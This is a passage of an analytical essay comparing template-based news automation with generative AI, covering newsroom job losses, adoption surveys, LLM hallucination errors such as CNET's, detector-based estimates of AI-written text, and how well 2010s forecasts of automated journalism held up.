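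Another difference is how much of the job the software could do. AP reporters spent part of each quarter on earnings stories, so automating those stories gave them more time for other work. MSN's contractors spent most of their time finding, retitling and illustrating articles, and once software could do that, Microsoft had little other work for them.

Even here, the employer and the workers gave different explanations. The contractors, speaking anonymously, said AI was replacing them. Microsoft said that it regularly evaluated its business and that the cuts were not a result of the pandemic. Six weeks later it also cut dozens of full-time MSN staff, many of them senior, according to Baker's *Microsoft jettisons dozens of full-time MSN jobs in favor of artificial intelligence*. Software for choosing headlines can't have done everything that senior editors did, so Microsoft was probably also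 cutting its overall spending on MSN.

### Newspapers were shrinking anyway

The number of MSN jobs was tiny compared with the losses at newspapers. Metzger (2025), in *State of Local News Report 2025*, uses official figures that cover everyone newspapers employ, including printers and advertising staff. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, a newsletter article by a former *Washington Post* journalist, adds a preliminary figure for December 2025 from a different official series. For Britain, the UK government's *Amplify* (2026) gives the number of journalists at the three largest local publishers, which now have about 60% of the market.

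| What the figure counts | Earlier | Later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US newspaper jobs (Metzger) | 365,460 (2005) | 91,550 (2024) | 75% |
| All US newspaper jobs, monthly series (*The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*) | 85,700 (December 2024) | 78,800 (December 2025) | 8% |
| Journalists at three UK publishers (UK government) | about 9,000 (2007) | about 3,000 (2022) | 67% |

Journalists outside newspapers have also fared badly. O'Dwyer's (2026), a public relations trade publication, reports that an index which also counts broadcasters, podcasters and newsletter writers put the number of local journalists at 7.8 for every 100,000 Americans, down from 40 in 2002. One of the two organisations behind the index, Rebuild Local News, campaigns for support for local journalism, but the fall is in line with the official figures.

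Newspaper jobs were disappearing long before automated stories appeared. American newspapers lost about 100,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, and lost them faster after the financial crisis, as the advertising that had paid for newspapers moved away from print. In Britain, RADAR opened to all local newsrooms only in 2018, eleven years into the fifteen-year period that the government's figures cover.

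Any effect of automation on jobs is hard to isolate because falling advertising revenue pushes newspapers both to cut staff and to look for cheap copy. If papers with automated stories turned out to have cut more jobs than others, the software might have caused the cuts, or the loss of advertising might have caused both the cuts and the automation. The comparison could also hide job losses caused by the software, because larger publishers, which could better afford it, may also have been better able to keep their staff.

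The effect may also be too small to see. *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025* finds a loss of 6,900 jobs that year by comparing December with December, but 5,800 by comparing annual averages. The difference of 1,100 comes only from the method. If templates had eliminated 300 jobs across the United States in a year, which would be a lot for a technique that most newspapers never used, nobody could have detected the loss in these statistics.

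### Generative AI and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

An LLM can help with far more of a journalist's work than a template can, so it could have a larger effect on jobs. The national figures to the end of 2025 don't show one yet. American newspaper jobs fell by an average of 7% a year between 2005 and 2024, and by 6.5% or 8% in 2025, depending on the method. The fall in 2024 was nearly the same as in 2025. The British publishers' losses also averaged about 7% a year between 2007 and 2022, all before ChatGPT could have had an effect. If generative AI were already removing large numbers of newspaper jobs, the decline should have sped up, unless some other pressure eased at the same time.

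Annual totals are slow to show a change, however, and 2026 has been a bad year. The *Washington Post* laid off more than 300 journalists early in the year, and the closure of the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* became public. In late summer, daily papers owned by McClatchy, Lee Enterprises and USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, had severe layoffs, according to Brier Dudley's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (Local News Initiative, 2026). Dudley reports that analysts expect newspaper revenue to fall by about 5% this year, mainly because of print advertising and slower growth in digital income. The price of newsprint rose by nearly 18% in a year. Dick Tofel, a co-founder of ProPublica, blamed the way financial firms run the big-city papers they own. These factors are enough to explain heavy cuts without AI, but they don't rule out that AI contributed.

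Generative AI may also eliminate journalists' jobs without writing any stories for their employers. Search engines now summarise the news on their results pages, and people who read the summary may not visit the newspaper's site. Metzger found that monthly page views at 100 of the largest American newspapers had fallen by more than 45% in four years, and that only 11 of the papers had grown. A year later, Editor & Publisher's *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) reported a 50% drop in traffic to local papers' sites. Fewer visits mean less advertising and fewer chances to sell subscriptions.

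Metzger says only that the drop coincided with AI summaries. Part of it must have other causes, since the four years he describes began before ChatGPT existed. Nearly a third of news consumers surveyed in Chicago said they got news from creators on social media. Still, AI summaries look more important than automated writing, because they affect newspapers whether or not the newspapers use AI themselves.

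Employers' explanations for job cuts may not be reliable. MSN's contractors blamed AI while Microsoft avoided mentioning it, but other employers could have a motive to blame AI themselves. A chief executive who has to cut staff because revenue is falling may prefer to announce a move to AI, which sounds more like a plan. The explanation is convincing when the company can show which tasks the software has taken over and that the people who left did those tasks. Even then, it helps to know whether similar companies without the software made similar cuts.

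Asking journalists about AI mostly measures what they expect. Peña-Fernández, Meso-Ayerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Without journalists, there is no journalism*, reviewed 223 texts and found that journalists both feared for their jobs and hoped to escape routine work. Publishers also expected job losses. The review appeared months after ChatGPT's release, when few newsrooms had much experience with it, so the attitudes it describes were formed largely by template-based automation.

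### More coverage, or easier cuts?

Automation added coverage with AP's reports on small companies and Sweden's house-sale stories, which few reporters had been writing. Most of MittMedia's match reports did not add coverage, so publishers and vendors are wrong to say that automation in general did.

Critics suspect that automation made later cuts easier, because an editor who can fill a page without a reporter finds it harder to argue for keeping one. If so, publishers with automated stories should have cut more deeply than similar publishers without them. The *Washington Post* and Gannett were prominent users of templates and have made heavy cuts, but so have newspapers of every kind. The method used to measure how AP's stories affected share trading would be much less informative about jobs, because newspapers chose when to adopt automation, often under the same financial pressure that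 led to layoffs.

The order of events suggests a weaker version of the critics' argument. In most cases the cuts came first, and automated stories such as AP's earnings reports and RADAR's local copy filled some of the gaps. A newspaper without a business reporter could still print a story about the local factory's results, so readers had less reason to notice that the reporter was gone. That may have made the next cut easier to accept, though this would be hard to prove unless publishers admitted it.

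The *Southern Illinoisan*, a regional paper in Marion, Illinois, has three news reporters and two sports reporters. If it bought automated match reports, its managers could send one of the sports reporters to council meetings or employ one fewer reporter, and the sports page would look the same in either case.

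## How does generative AI in newsrooms differ from templates?

The *Southern Illinoisan* would need a supplier, a contract and a reliable source of results to publish template-based match reports. A reporter needs only a phone and some notes from the game to have a chatbot draft one, and the paper's managers may never find out.

| | Template | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Structured data | Almost any text, and often sound or images |
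| Cost of a new type of story | Hours or days of writing rules | A few sentences of instructions, then a check of every story |
| Who can start | Usually a newsroom with a vendor or developers | Any journalist |
| Range of tasks | Writing one type of story | Research, transcription, translation, editing, headlines, drafts |
| Typical error | A wrong number or a faulty rule, repeated wherever it applies | Also statements that appear in no source, different each time |

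### Any text will do

Templates need structured data. *Kauppalehti* could not automate its earnings coverage without it, and MittMedia's supplier had to phone referees to get it. An LLM can work from notes, press releases or reports. Bartleman and colleagues cite systems that write match summaries from video and articles from transcripts of legislative debates.

Newsrooms can therefore use AI on subjects that templates never reached, such as council meetings, which produce nothing like a sports box score. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* built a tool called Scribe that transcribes videos of public meetings so that its reporters can follow many towns and school districts. The *New York Times* built one that summarises podcasts from the "manosphere", a loose network of online shows aimed at men. Both examples come from the *Future Newsrooms Study 2026* (2026), by FT Strategies, the *Financial Times*'s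 media consultancy, and WAN-IFRA, an international association of news publishers.

An LLM that had Inventure Foods' regulatory filing might also have found the better story in the company's 2014 results, that an acquisition was doing worse than hoped. But the filing came out days after AP's story, and a journalist would still have had to check the claim.

Writing whole stories is only a small part of what journalists use AI for. In late 2024, the Reuters Institute asked 1,004 British journalists about 31 tasks. At least once a month, 49% used AI for transcription or captions, 33% for translation and 30% for checking grammar or copy-editing. Another 22% used it monthly for story research and 16% for writing parts of articles, such as headlines. Only 10% used it monthly to write first drafts, which is what newsrooms used templates for.

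### When is a template still cheaper?

A new type of story costs an LLM user very little to set up, but someone then has to check each story. A tested template costs more to set up and afterwards needs only spot checks. If *T* is the time it takes to write and test a template, *r* the time it takes to check one LLM story and *n* the number of stories, then roughly:

```
time with a template  =  T
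time with an LLM      =  n × r
equal when            n = T / r
```

RADAR's reporters wrote about two templates a week, so each template took about 20 hours. If checking an LLM's story against its sources took ten minutes, which is an invented figure, the two methods would take the same time at 120 stories. RADAR got about 200 local versions from each template, and checking 200 LLM stories would take 33 hours, so the template would be faster. A local paper that wanted versions for 20 villages would need only a little over three hours with an LLM.

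For AP's earnings reports, a template is clearly the better choice. Checking 4,000 LLM-written stories a quarter at ten minutes each would take 667 hours, more than one full-time job. AP's rules require it to review LLM output, which is probably one reason its earnings stories still came from Wordsmith in November 2025. If editors came to trust a model enough to check only a sample, *r* would fall sharply and the template would lose its advantage.

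Building the tools has also become cheaper. In 2015 a custom system from Automated Insights cost at least $10,000 a month. Cronkite School's *A Field Report*, by Djordje Padejski, studies 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. It concludes that technical capacity no longer limits experiments, because journalists and small teams can build prototypes themselves.

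### Who decides?

Templates usually came into newsrooms through managers, who had to approve the money and the developers. Jairo Mejia, who wrote his own program at Efe's Washington bureau, was an exception because he could code. A chatbot lets any reporter automate stories without knowing how to code or going through a manager.

In *Breaking News*, Brigham, Gao and colleagues (2024) found journalists from two local outlets, one in southern California and one in a small Mediterranean country, asking a chatbot to write articles. The conversations came from WildChat, a public set of 650,000 that other researchers had collected by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Brigham, Gao and colleagues matched the journalists' conversations to 111 published stories.

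To measure how much the journalists had changed, they used a score called ROUGE-L:

```
ROUGE-L = words that the draft and the published article share, in the same order
          / words in the draft
```

The median was 0.62, so in a typical case more than three fifths of the chatbot's words appeared in the same order in the published story. Any two articles on the same subject will share some words by chance, but the researchers cite work in other fields where 0.5 is considered high. Most of the stories were published on the day of the conversation or the day after.

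About 18% of the material the journalists pasted in was other outlets' articles, and 9% may have been private conversations, which then became part of a public dataset. One user asked for a rewrite of another outlet's article and added "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them", but also asked for credit to be given for very sensitive information. Examples from two outlets can't show how common this is, but they show that by 2024 a journalist could do it without a vendor, a data feed or a template. The outlets' editors may not have known.

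The Reuters Institute's survey also suggests that individual journalists are making many of the decisions about using AI. After allowing for age and gender, it found no significant difference in AI use between freelancers and staff, whereas a freelancer in 2015 could not realistically have used Wordsmith. Story research ranked fourth among the tasks journalists used AI for themselves, but eighth among the tasks they had seen it used for at their outlet. One explanation the institute offers is that some journalists don't feel comfortable telling colleagues that they use AI.

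Managers still choose the official tools. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), a review of 209 publications, describes newsroom adoption as mostly top-down and led by vendors, with little involvement of journalists. Dmitry Shishkin, an adviser to the FT Strategies study, said that technology and marketing chiefs, not editorial staff, were buying the tools. In that study, 34% of newsrooms had no one in charge of AI, and another 23% had an executive outside the newsroom in charge. 57% of British journalists said their outlet used only tools made by other companies.

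These accounts are consistent if managers buy one set of tools while reporters use another. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that editorial judgement can move to LLMs in this way without anyone making it a policy. Newsrooms that bought templates knew roughly how many automated stories they published, but those whose reporters use chatbots on their own may not.

### How fast has it spread?

Researchers are trying harder to track generative AI than they did templates. The Reuters Institute's *This journalist built a database tracking thousands of cases of AI adoption* describes J·Index, Katya Gorchinskaya's collection of examples from 142 countries. Such a collection still doesn't show the rate of adoption, so the best evidence comes from surveys.

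Digiday's *How publishers from Dow Jones and Business Insider to People Inc* reports how many publishers said their companies used AI. *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) summarises a survey of journalists by Cision, a public relations software company. Medianet, an Australian media database company, surveyed journalists in Australia. The FT Strategies study had 448 respondents in 86 countries, mostly editors-in-chief and executives, according to *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds* (Mayhew, 2026).

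| Survey | Who answered | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, August–November 2024 | 1,004 UK journalists, broadly representative | Own use of AI for 31 tasks | 56% at least weekly, 16% never |
| Digiday, late 2025 | Publishers | Any use of AI by the company | 93%, up from 42% in 2022 |
| Abramo, 2026 | Nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets | Own use of AI | About 80%, up from about 67% a year earlier |
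| Medianet, 2026 | Australian journalists | Use of AI in the newsroom | 54% |
| FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA, 2026 | 448 people, mostly leaders | AI in daily production, by task | 78% for transcription and translation, typically 21–40% for other tasks |

Survey results on AI use depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Reuters Institute got its 56% by showing journalists the list of tasks. When it asked how often they worked with AI, without the list, 36% of men and 30% of women said at least weekly. The list raised the result by reminding people what counts as AI.

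Surveys also differ in what they count as AI. The Reuters Institute's definition included rule-based automation, so a journalist who used only templates could have said yes. Digiday's 42% for 2022 must mostly reflect older software, because ChatGPT came out only late that year. The rise to 93% therefore covers every kind of AI.

Several of the organisations also have commercial interests. Cision and Medianet serve people who pitch stories to journalists, and FT Strategies advises media companies on AI. Mayhew's article is sponsored content produced with FT Strategies. These interests are a reason for caution about the study's recommendations, which include specialised training and AI specialists inside the newsroom. They are less of a reason to doubt the adoption figures, since a consultancy selling help with AI gains little from exaggerating how much newsrooms already use it.

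Even the lowest of these figures is far above any from the template period. In 2023, about a decade after the technique became well known, 7% of British journalists knew of software in their newsroom that turned data into news texts. About two years after ChatGPT's release, more than half of British journalists reported using some form of AI every week.

But the gap almost disappears if the comparison is limited to writing stories. In 2024, 10% of British journalists used AI for first drafts at least monthly, which is close to the 7%. The first figure is about journalists' own work and the second is about what people knew of their newsroom, so they show only that both rates are low. In the 2026 study, drafting was also among the slowest uses to spread, along with story planning and image creation. FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA think this is because readers see mistakes in these tasks and blame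 the journalist.

In the same study, only 10% of newsrooms let AI transcribe or translate autonomously, and no more than 4% did so for any other task. Most newsrooms in 2026 thus gave LLMs less autonomy than AP had given its earnings template by the end of 2014.

### A new kind of error

Templates and LLMs can both print a wrong number or apply a bad rule, but LLMs can also hallucinate, stating things that no source contains.

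The best-known early case is CNET, an American technology site. In January 2023 it drew attention for publishing articles, including financial advice, under the byline "CNET Money", with a note that an AI engine had assisted and that staff had reviewed, fact-checked and edited them. After outsiders found errors in one, CNET audited all 77 of its AI-assisted stories and corrected 41 (53%). Some of the faults were minor, but one article stated that $10,000 at 3% interest would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300. A template that multiplied the deposit by the rate would have made this mistake only if its author had written the mistake into it.

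AP's reported error rate of about 1% for its earnings stories isn't directly comparable to CNET's, because CNET reviewed every story, while AP's figure probably covers only errors that somebody noticed. Even so, a full audit would surely not have found errors in half of AP's stories.

A month later, *Men's Journal* published AI-generated health and fitness articles that also contained many factual errors despite a claim of human editing, Nishal and Diakopoulos write in *Envisioning the Applications and Implications of Generative AI for News Media* (2024). They also report that CNET's software wrote quickly, but editing its drafts took longer than editing a journalist's work. One would expect this when the editor can't ask the writer where a fact came from.

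LLM errors can also be harder to spot. Readers noticed at once when Lede AI's template printed the name of a blank field in place of a team's nickname. An LLM that wasn't given the nickname might leave it out or make up a plausible one that only people at the school would recognise as wrong. Correcting a template's rule fixes every later story, but correcting an LLM's sentence fixes only the story it appears in.

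An LLM can also use background knowledge to avoid some of the mistakes that templates made. With information about Netflix's share split, it might have flagged a 71% fall in the share price, and it might have rejected a 2017 report of an earthquake dated 2025 if it had the current date.

CNET's errors are a poor guide to current software. In 2023 Nishal and Diakopoulos advised newsrooms to use LLMs mainly on documents and other text, partly because the models were bad at mathematics. Models have since become very good at it, and a current one would be unlikely to confuse interest with a balance. Invented details have become rarer too, but they have not disappeared, and rare errors are harder for editors to catch. If half of all drafts contain an error, an editor looks for one each time, but if only one in 200 does, an editor who reads 20 a day will go about ten days between errors and may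 well stop looking closely. Sorrentino and colleagues list this over-reliance, known as automation bias, among the ways that judgement passes to the software.

The risk is greatest when no editor checks the text before publication. The Cronkite School study found that reader-facing AI summaries and news chatbots were much more prone to errors and embarrassment than tools journalists used internally. BBC journalists could prepare for every possible election result in 2019, but no one can anticipate every question readers might ask a chatbot. Many readers already see such text. In Simon's nine-country survey, 20% had come across a bullet-point AI summary of the news in the past week.

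### Rules for the facts, a model for the words

A newsroom can combine the techniques by letting rules or a database supply the facts and an LLM write the sentences. This sketch uses Inventure's figures, and no newsroom's actual code:

```
1  RULES    adjusted earnings 11 cents, forecast 13 cents, verdict: missed
2  LLM      write three sentences using only the facts above
3  CHECK    every number in the draft must be in the list
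            the draft's verdict must match the rule's verdict
4  EDITOR   read, correct, publish
```

The check would stop a draft that gave adjusted earnings of 12 cents, but not one that said earnings missed forecasts "as demand for frozen berries weakened", because that clause contains no number and agrees with the verdict. The program could use a second LLM to look for claims that aren't in the list. This would catch many of them, but the check would then depend on the same kind of software it was checking.

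This hybrid arrangement gives more varied wording than a template and makes it cheap to add languages. The BBC might not have needed a separate Welsh template in 2019, though it would still have needed a Welsh-speaking editor. A hybrid still needs a feed and rules that decide what counts as a miss. The feed was the bigger maintenance job for the weather program SumTime, so a hybrid may save a newsroom only the smaller part of its costs.

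AP also has little to gain from livelier earnings stories, because an investor who reads one a quarter won't tire of the wording. Some of AP's customers were wary of AI as well. A publisher of weekly football reports has more reason to switch from templates, because its readers see the repeated wording more often.

Hybrids look most promising where readers want answers about their own situation. The Cronkite study describes a small group of publishers whose tools help people with property taxes, evictions or restaurant inspections. Public records already contain many of the relevant facts, so an LLM could put them into words without having to generate them itself.

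### Is the template period a good reference class?

One reason to use the history of templates to predict the effects of generative AI is that newsrooms are the same kind of organisation that adopted templates slowly. The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan made a general version of this argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

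Much of what newsrooms have done so far fits that view. Padejski found that the 160 projects in the Cronkite study mostly helped newsrooms do their existing work faster, and together did not fundamentally change how organisations produce, distribute or pay for journalism. His sample contains only projects that newsrooms had made public, which are probably the more ambitious ones, so the typical newsroom has presumably changed less.

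Editors' demand for accuracy also slows adoption. For *On Controlled Change*, Dodds, Yeung and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 editors, journalists and innovation managers in Dutch media, who described writing guidelines, trying out tools to see whether they were needed, and testing the tools' limits before relying on them. However, people responsible for introducing AI are likely to describe the process as under control, and the WildChat conversations show journalists who had skipped most of these steps. Interviews may therefore reflect a newsroom's policy more accurately than what its reporters do.

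Limited demand for routine stories should also hold generative AI back, as it did templates. Making match reports cheaper to write doesn't make more people want to read them. All About Newspapers' *WAN-IFRA’s 6th AI report reveals publishers’ perspective on value equation* reports that 75% of publishers saw efficiency gains from AI but only 9% could point to direct revenue gains. Time saved is still the usual measure of success, as it was at AP in 2015, and 42% of newsrooms in the FT Strategies study used it as their main measure. British journalists who used AI often were no happier with the time they had for complex and creative work than those who used it less, although the survey can't show how they felt before they started using AI.

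One argument against using the template period as a guide to generative AI is that the obstacles have changed. Newsrooms that wanted templates lacked data and money. When FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA surveyed 216 people about what was holding back wider use of AI, allowing more than one answer, only 29% chose lack of budget and 28% chose problems with data. Lack of skills was the most common answer, at 61%, followed by cultural resistance at 52% and unclear uses at 45%. Training and persuasion can be slow, but a newsroom can start on them without waiting for a data supplier.

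Templates also had only one use, producing routine stories, and demand for those was limited. A newsroom with no interest in automated match reports may still want generative AI for transcripts, translations and summaries of long documents. Readers never see these, so their limited appetite for routine stories doesn't predict how much newsrooms will use them. A forecast based on templates would therefore have badly underestimated how many journalists now use AI, though it would have been much more accurate about automated stories alone.

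The argument about organisations also has a gap when applied to news, because much of the change doesn't need a newsroom's consent. Reporters can use chatbots before their employer has a policy, and search engines can summarise a paper's stories whatever its editors think of AI. Padejski found that newsrooms worried most about AI's threat to their traffic and business models, yet had built few tools to deal with it. If so, slow organisations may delay AI's benefits to newspapers much more than its harms.

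Generative AI improves much faster than templates did, and this is the hardest difference to allow for. AP's earnings template in 2025 was almost the same as in 2014, so an editor who had rejected templates because they couldn't explain a result had little reason to look again. An editor who rejected LLMs after the CNET affair was judging software that developers have since replaced several times. Freja Sofia Kalderén, a development editor at the Nordic publisher Bonnier, told FT Strategies and WAN-IFRA that she kept meeting colleagues who had tried AI and concluded that "it just hallucinates". Some of those colleagues were right about the tool they had tried, but they may have last used it a year or two earlier. Bonnier responded with workshops on what AI is and what it can do.

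## How well did the forecasts of the 2010s hold up?

Kris Hammond, the Northwestern professor who co-founded Narrative Science, made the best-known forecast about automated news. In Steven Levy's April 2012 *Wired* profile of the company, Hammond estimated that computers would write more than 90% of news within 15 years, which means by spring 2027 (Northwestern Engineering, *Wired Magazine Features Computer Journalism Start-Up Narrative Science*).

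Other writers altered the forecast as they repeated it. Big Think's *In 15 Years, Machines Will Do 90% of Journalism* replaced "news" with "journalism", which also includes gathering information. Boing Boing (2013) replaced the date with "soon". The blogger socraticgadfly (2015) quoted a version that gave the mid-2020s, and later reports gave 2030, perhaps because their writers counted 15 years from the wrong starting point. The original is the fairest version to score, since Hammond chose both the number and the term.

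Hammond had also told Lohr of the *New York Times* in September 2011 that a computer program would win a Pulitzer Prize within five years. He added, "I'll be damned if it's not our technology," according to Northwestern Engineering. No program had won by September 2016. That year he told the *Guardian* only that a machine would win "one day", in an article that The Baron, a website for former Reuters staff, reprinted. Bill Dedman wrote the stories in his Pulitzer-winning 1988 investigation of racist mortgage lending, but Justin Myers, AP's automation editor, argued in the same article that it counted as a win for a machine because it relied on computer analysis. That prize was awarded more than 20 years before Hammond made his forecast.

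### Nine stories for every one by a reporter

Hammond thought newswriting would expand enormously as software turned data into very cheap accounts of events that no journalist was covering. He did not expect computers to take over reporters' stories, and he thought the remaining reporters would keep their jobs. *What percentage of news would be written by computers in 15 years?* (Blackman, 2012) quotes the passage from Levy's profile.

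Both expectations can be true only if much more news is published. If reporters keep writing as many stories as before, computers must write nine for each of theirs to reach 90%, so total output must grow tenfold.

Hammond's forecast came true on AP's earnings desk within about two years, by the route he had described. Myers told the *Guardian* in 2016 that AP was covering 4,000 companies, up from 400, so 90% of the companies were additions. The same did not happen elsewhere, because few other subjects had the volume and the data.

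### How researchers measure the share

Researchers now estimate how much text AI has written by running large samples through detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of LLMs' prose. A detector can flag human writing by mistake (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). If both error rates are known, the flagged share can be corrected:

```
true share = (flagged share - false positive rate)
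             / (1 - false negative rate - false positive rate)
```

The best measurement for newspapers comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They used a detector called Pangram to label 186,507 articles as human, AI-generated or mixed. The articles came from 1,528 American newspapers and were published online between June and September 2025. As a check, they ran Pangram on 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT's release, and it wrongly flagged 5, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than 200 of the 186,507 newspaper articles, and it flagged roughly 17,000.

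Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, so their comparison with a rival detector, GPTZero, is a useful check. On a test set of 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with 78.4% of Pangram's AI labels and 98.4% of its human ones. Applying those rates to the whole collection gives an AI share of 8.6%, close to Pangram's 9.1%, though the two detectors label a fair number of individual articles differently.

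For the wider web, Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English-language articles and lists dated between January 2020 and March 2026. Graphite, a marketing agency, averaged the results of three detectors, with a false positive rate of about 1.7% and a false negative rate of about 1.1%. Correcting for these errors with the formula only lowers its latest estimate of the AI-written share from 49.9% to 49.6%. The agency's first study had put the share about three points higher. It used a single detector, which had a false positive rate of 4.2% according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). However, Graphite measured the false negative rate on articles that models had written in one go, and a draft that a person had reworked would probably be harder to detect.

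Two other teams sampled web pages of every kind from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web: Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, for the Pew Research Center, and Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*.

| What the researchers counted | Date | Share written by AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US newspaper articles, AI-generated only | Summer 2025 | 5.2% | Russell and colleagues |
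| US newspaper articles, AI-generated or mixed | Summer 2025 | 9.1% | Russell and colleagues |
| The same, papers with a circulation above 100,000 | Summer 2025 | 1.7% | Russell and colleagues |
| New English-language web articles, mostly AI | Early 2026 | 49.9% | Graphite |
| English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
| All English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
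| All English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages in all languages | August 2026 | About 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| Pages on the most central sites | August 2026 | 11.6% | Visokay and colleagues |

The 10% and 32.8% figures describe nearly the same thing a month apart, and both teams used the detector Open Pangram. The gap seems to come mostly from differences in method. Bestvater and colleagues counted pages that the detector flagged as written or substantially edited by AI. Visokay and colleagues included AI-edited pages more broadly, added a second detector for English and corrected for the AI text that detectors miss. A threefold difference between two careful studies is a good reason not to rely on any single figure for the web.

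The "over a third" figure may also be inaccurate. Only 10% to 15% of the pages carried a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center, and sites that date their pages may differ from the rest.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Hammond's forecast was about news, so the newspaper figures are the best comparison. The web articles include marketing copy and product lists, which he might not have counted as news.

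The share would be even lower if it counted articles read instead of articles published, because the papers with the most readers use AI least. At papers with a circulation below 100,000, 9.3% of articles contained AI text, against 1.7% at larger ones. If, hypothetically, the larger papers accounted for 80% of newspaper reading, about 3% of the articles people read would contain AI text. The pattern is probably similar on the web, since Graphite reports from a separate study that AI-generated articles rarely appear in Google's or ChatGPT's results.

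AI wrote somewhere between 5.2% and 9.1% of the words in newspapers, because humans wrote part of each mixed article. If AI wrote half the words in the mixed articles, and all articles were equally long, its share would be about 7%.

The meaning of "written by" is harder to settle. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a person may use AI to outline, draft, rewrite or edit, and these uses leave different amounts of AI text in the result. Russell and colleagues found an article in the *Calexico Chronicle*, a local paper in California, that the detector classified as human-written except for one quotation about a school grant. Someone had probably sent the reporter an AI-written quotation.

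A person wrote every sentence in AP's earnings template, so a detector would probably label stories made from it as human-written. The newspaper figures may therefore leave out the kind of story Hammond had in mind. Including such stories would raise the share by an unknown amount, though surely not to 90%.

Hammond's figure is reachable only under a very broad definition of news. Automated Insights claimed to produce over 70 million fantasy-football draft reports and match recaps a season. Russell and colleagues' collection would come to about 750,000 articles over a full year. Even if American newspapers published ten times that many, these reports and recaps would have made up 90% of the combined total years before Hammond's deadline.

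Few people would accept this count, because some of what his company produced was a reasonable service for customers but not quite news. When Narrative Science covered children's baseball, its software left out dropped catches because parents didn't want to read about them. At the request of Big Ten officials, it also found ways to praise the conference's players when they lost.

Blackman, who wrote about law and technology, asked in the title of a 2012 post what share of the news computers would write, and apparently answered "15%" himself. He gave no reasoning, but 15% is much closer to the newspaper figures than Hammond's 90%.

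### The amount, the date and the mechanism

Hammond's forecast of 90% was too high. About a tenth of newspaper articles contained AI text in 2025, and about half of new web articles were mostly AI-generated in early 2026. The newspaper measurement is more than a year old, and the share has probably grown since, but it would have to grow tenfold by spring to match his forecast.

He was also wrong about the date, though how wrong depends on what happens next. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of all web pages with AI text rose by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026. At that pace it would reach 90% in about 2034. The share for English-only pages, rising by 10.8 points a year, would reach 90% around the end of 2031. Both projections are uncertain, because Graphite's figure for the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite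 attributes this to publishers finding that AI articles do badly in search. If the share of new articles stays at 50%, the share of all articles can't rise above that.

Hammond expected software to work from structured data and cover events that journalists ignored. Weather suits that method, and it had the most AI text of any newspaper topic. At Advance Publications, a newspaper group, 81% of weather articles contained some. But the next highest newspaper topics were science and technology, at 16.1%, and health, at 11.7%, and neither is usually reported from structured data.

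The writers also differed from those he imagined, since much of the AI text came from people who already wrote for newspapers. Of 34,608 named authors in the collection, 1,453 had at least one article with AI text, and more than half of those published mostly mixed articles. A few cases came closer to his idea of coverage without journalists, such as the *Argonaut*, an outlet that consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of reporters who seem not to exist.

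The difference in mechanism affects accuracy as well as credit. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and found made-up or unsupported claims in 41, compared with 5 of 100 labelled human. These included invented quotations, which a template working from a results table can't produce. If computers do eventually write 90% of news, Hammond will have been right about the number, but the software will have very little in common with the Narrative Science products he was selling, which Salesforce withdrew a year before ChatGPT came out.

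### Business documents and jobs

In October 2015 the research firm Gartner predicted that machines would write 20% of business content by 2018, and it listed shareholder reports, legal documents and press releases among the candidates. Nobody measured the share in 2018, and probably nobody could have, since most business documents are private. Press releases are public, however, and Aerts (2026), in *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, reports that 48% of releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI-generated text in June 2026, about double the rate a year earlier.

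So the share of press releases that "contained AI-generated text" had passed 20% by mid-2025 at the latest, perhaps seven years after Gartner's date, though that is a weaker condition than "authored by machines". Aerts wrote for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection and benefits when people think they need it. Still, Gartner seems to have been closer than Hammond, because it named a lower share and a kind of writing whose authors care less about sounding formulaic.

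Forecasts about jobs were more cautious. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated an 11% probability that computers could take over the work of reporters and correspondents, perhaps within a decade or two. The *Guardian* cited this research in 2016 as evidence that journalism was among the jobs least at risk. One outcome can't disprove a probability, and Frey and Osborne were estimating what technology could do, not how many people would lose their jobs, so the huge fall in newspaper employment doesn't count against them. Their reasoning has held up less well, since it treated creative work as one of the main obstacles to automation and LLMs now write fluent prose on almost any subject.

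Vendors and editors promised that no reporters would lose their jobs to templates. Hammond told Levy so, and Myers insisted that automating drudgery freed journalists for better work. The promise held up fairly well for newspaper staff, because templates could do few of their tasks, but less well for freelancers.

### The view from 2021

By 2021, forecasters had about a decade of evidence on automated news. AP had found no second subject as large as company earnings, and adoption elsewhere had stalled. The sensible forecast for 2026 was that a minority of newsrooms would still be producing template stories, in somewhat larger numbers, about earnings, sport, weather and house sales.

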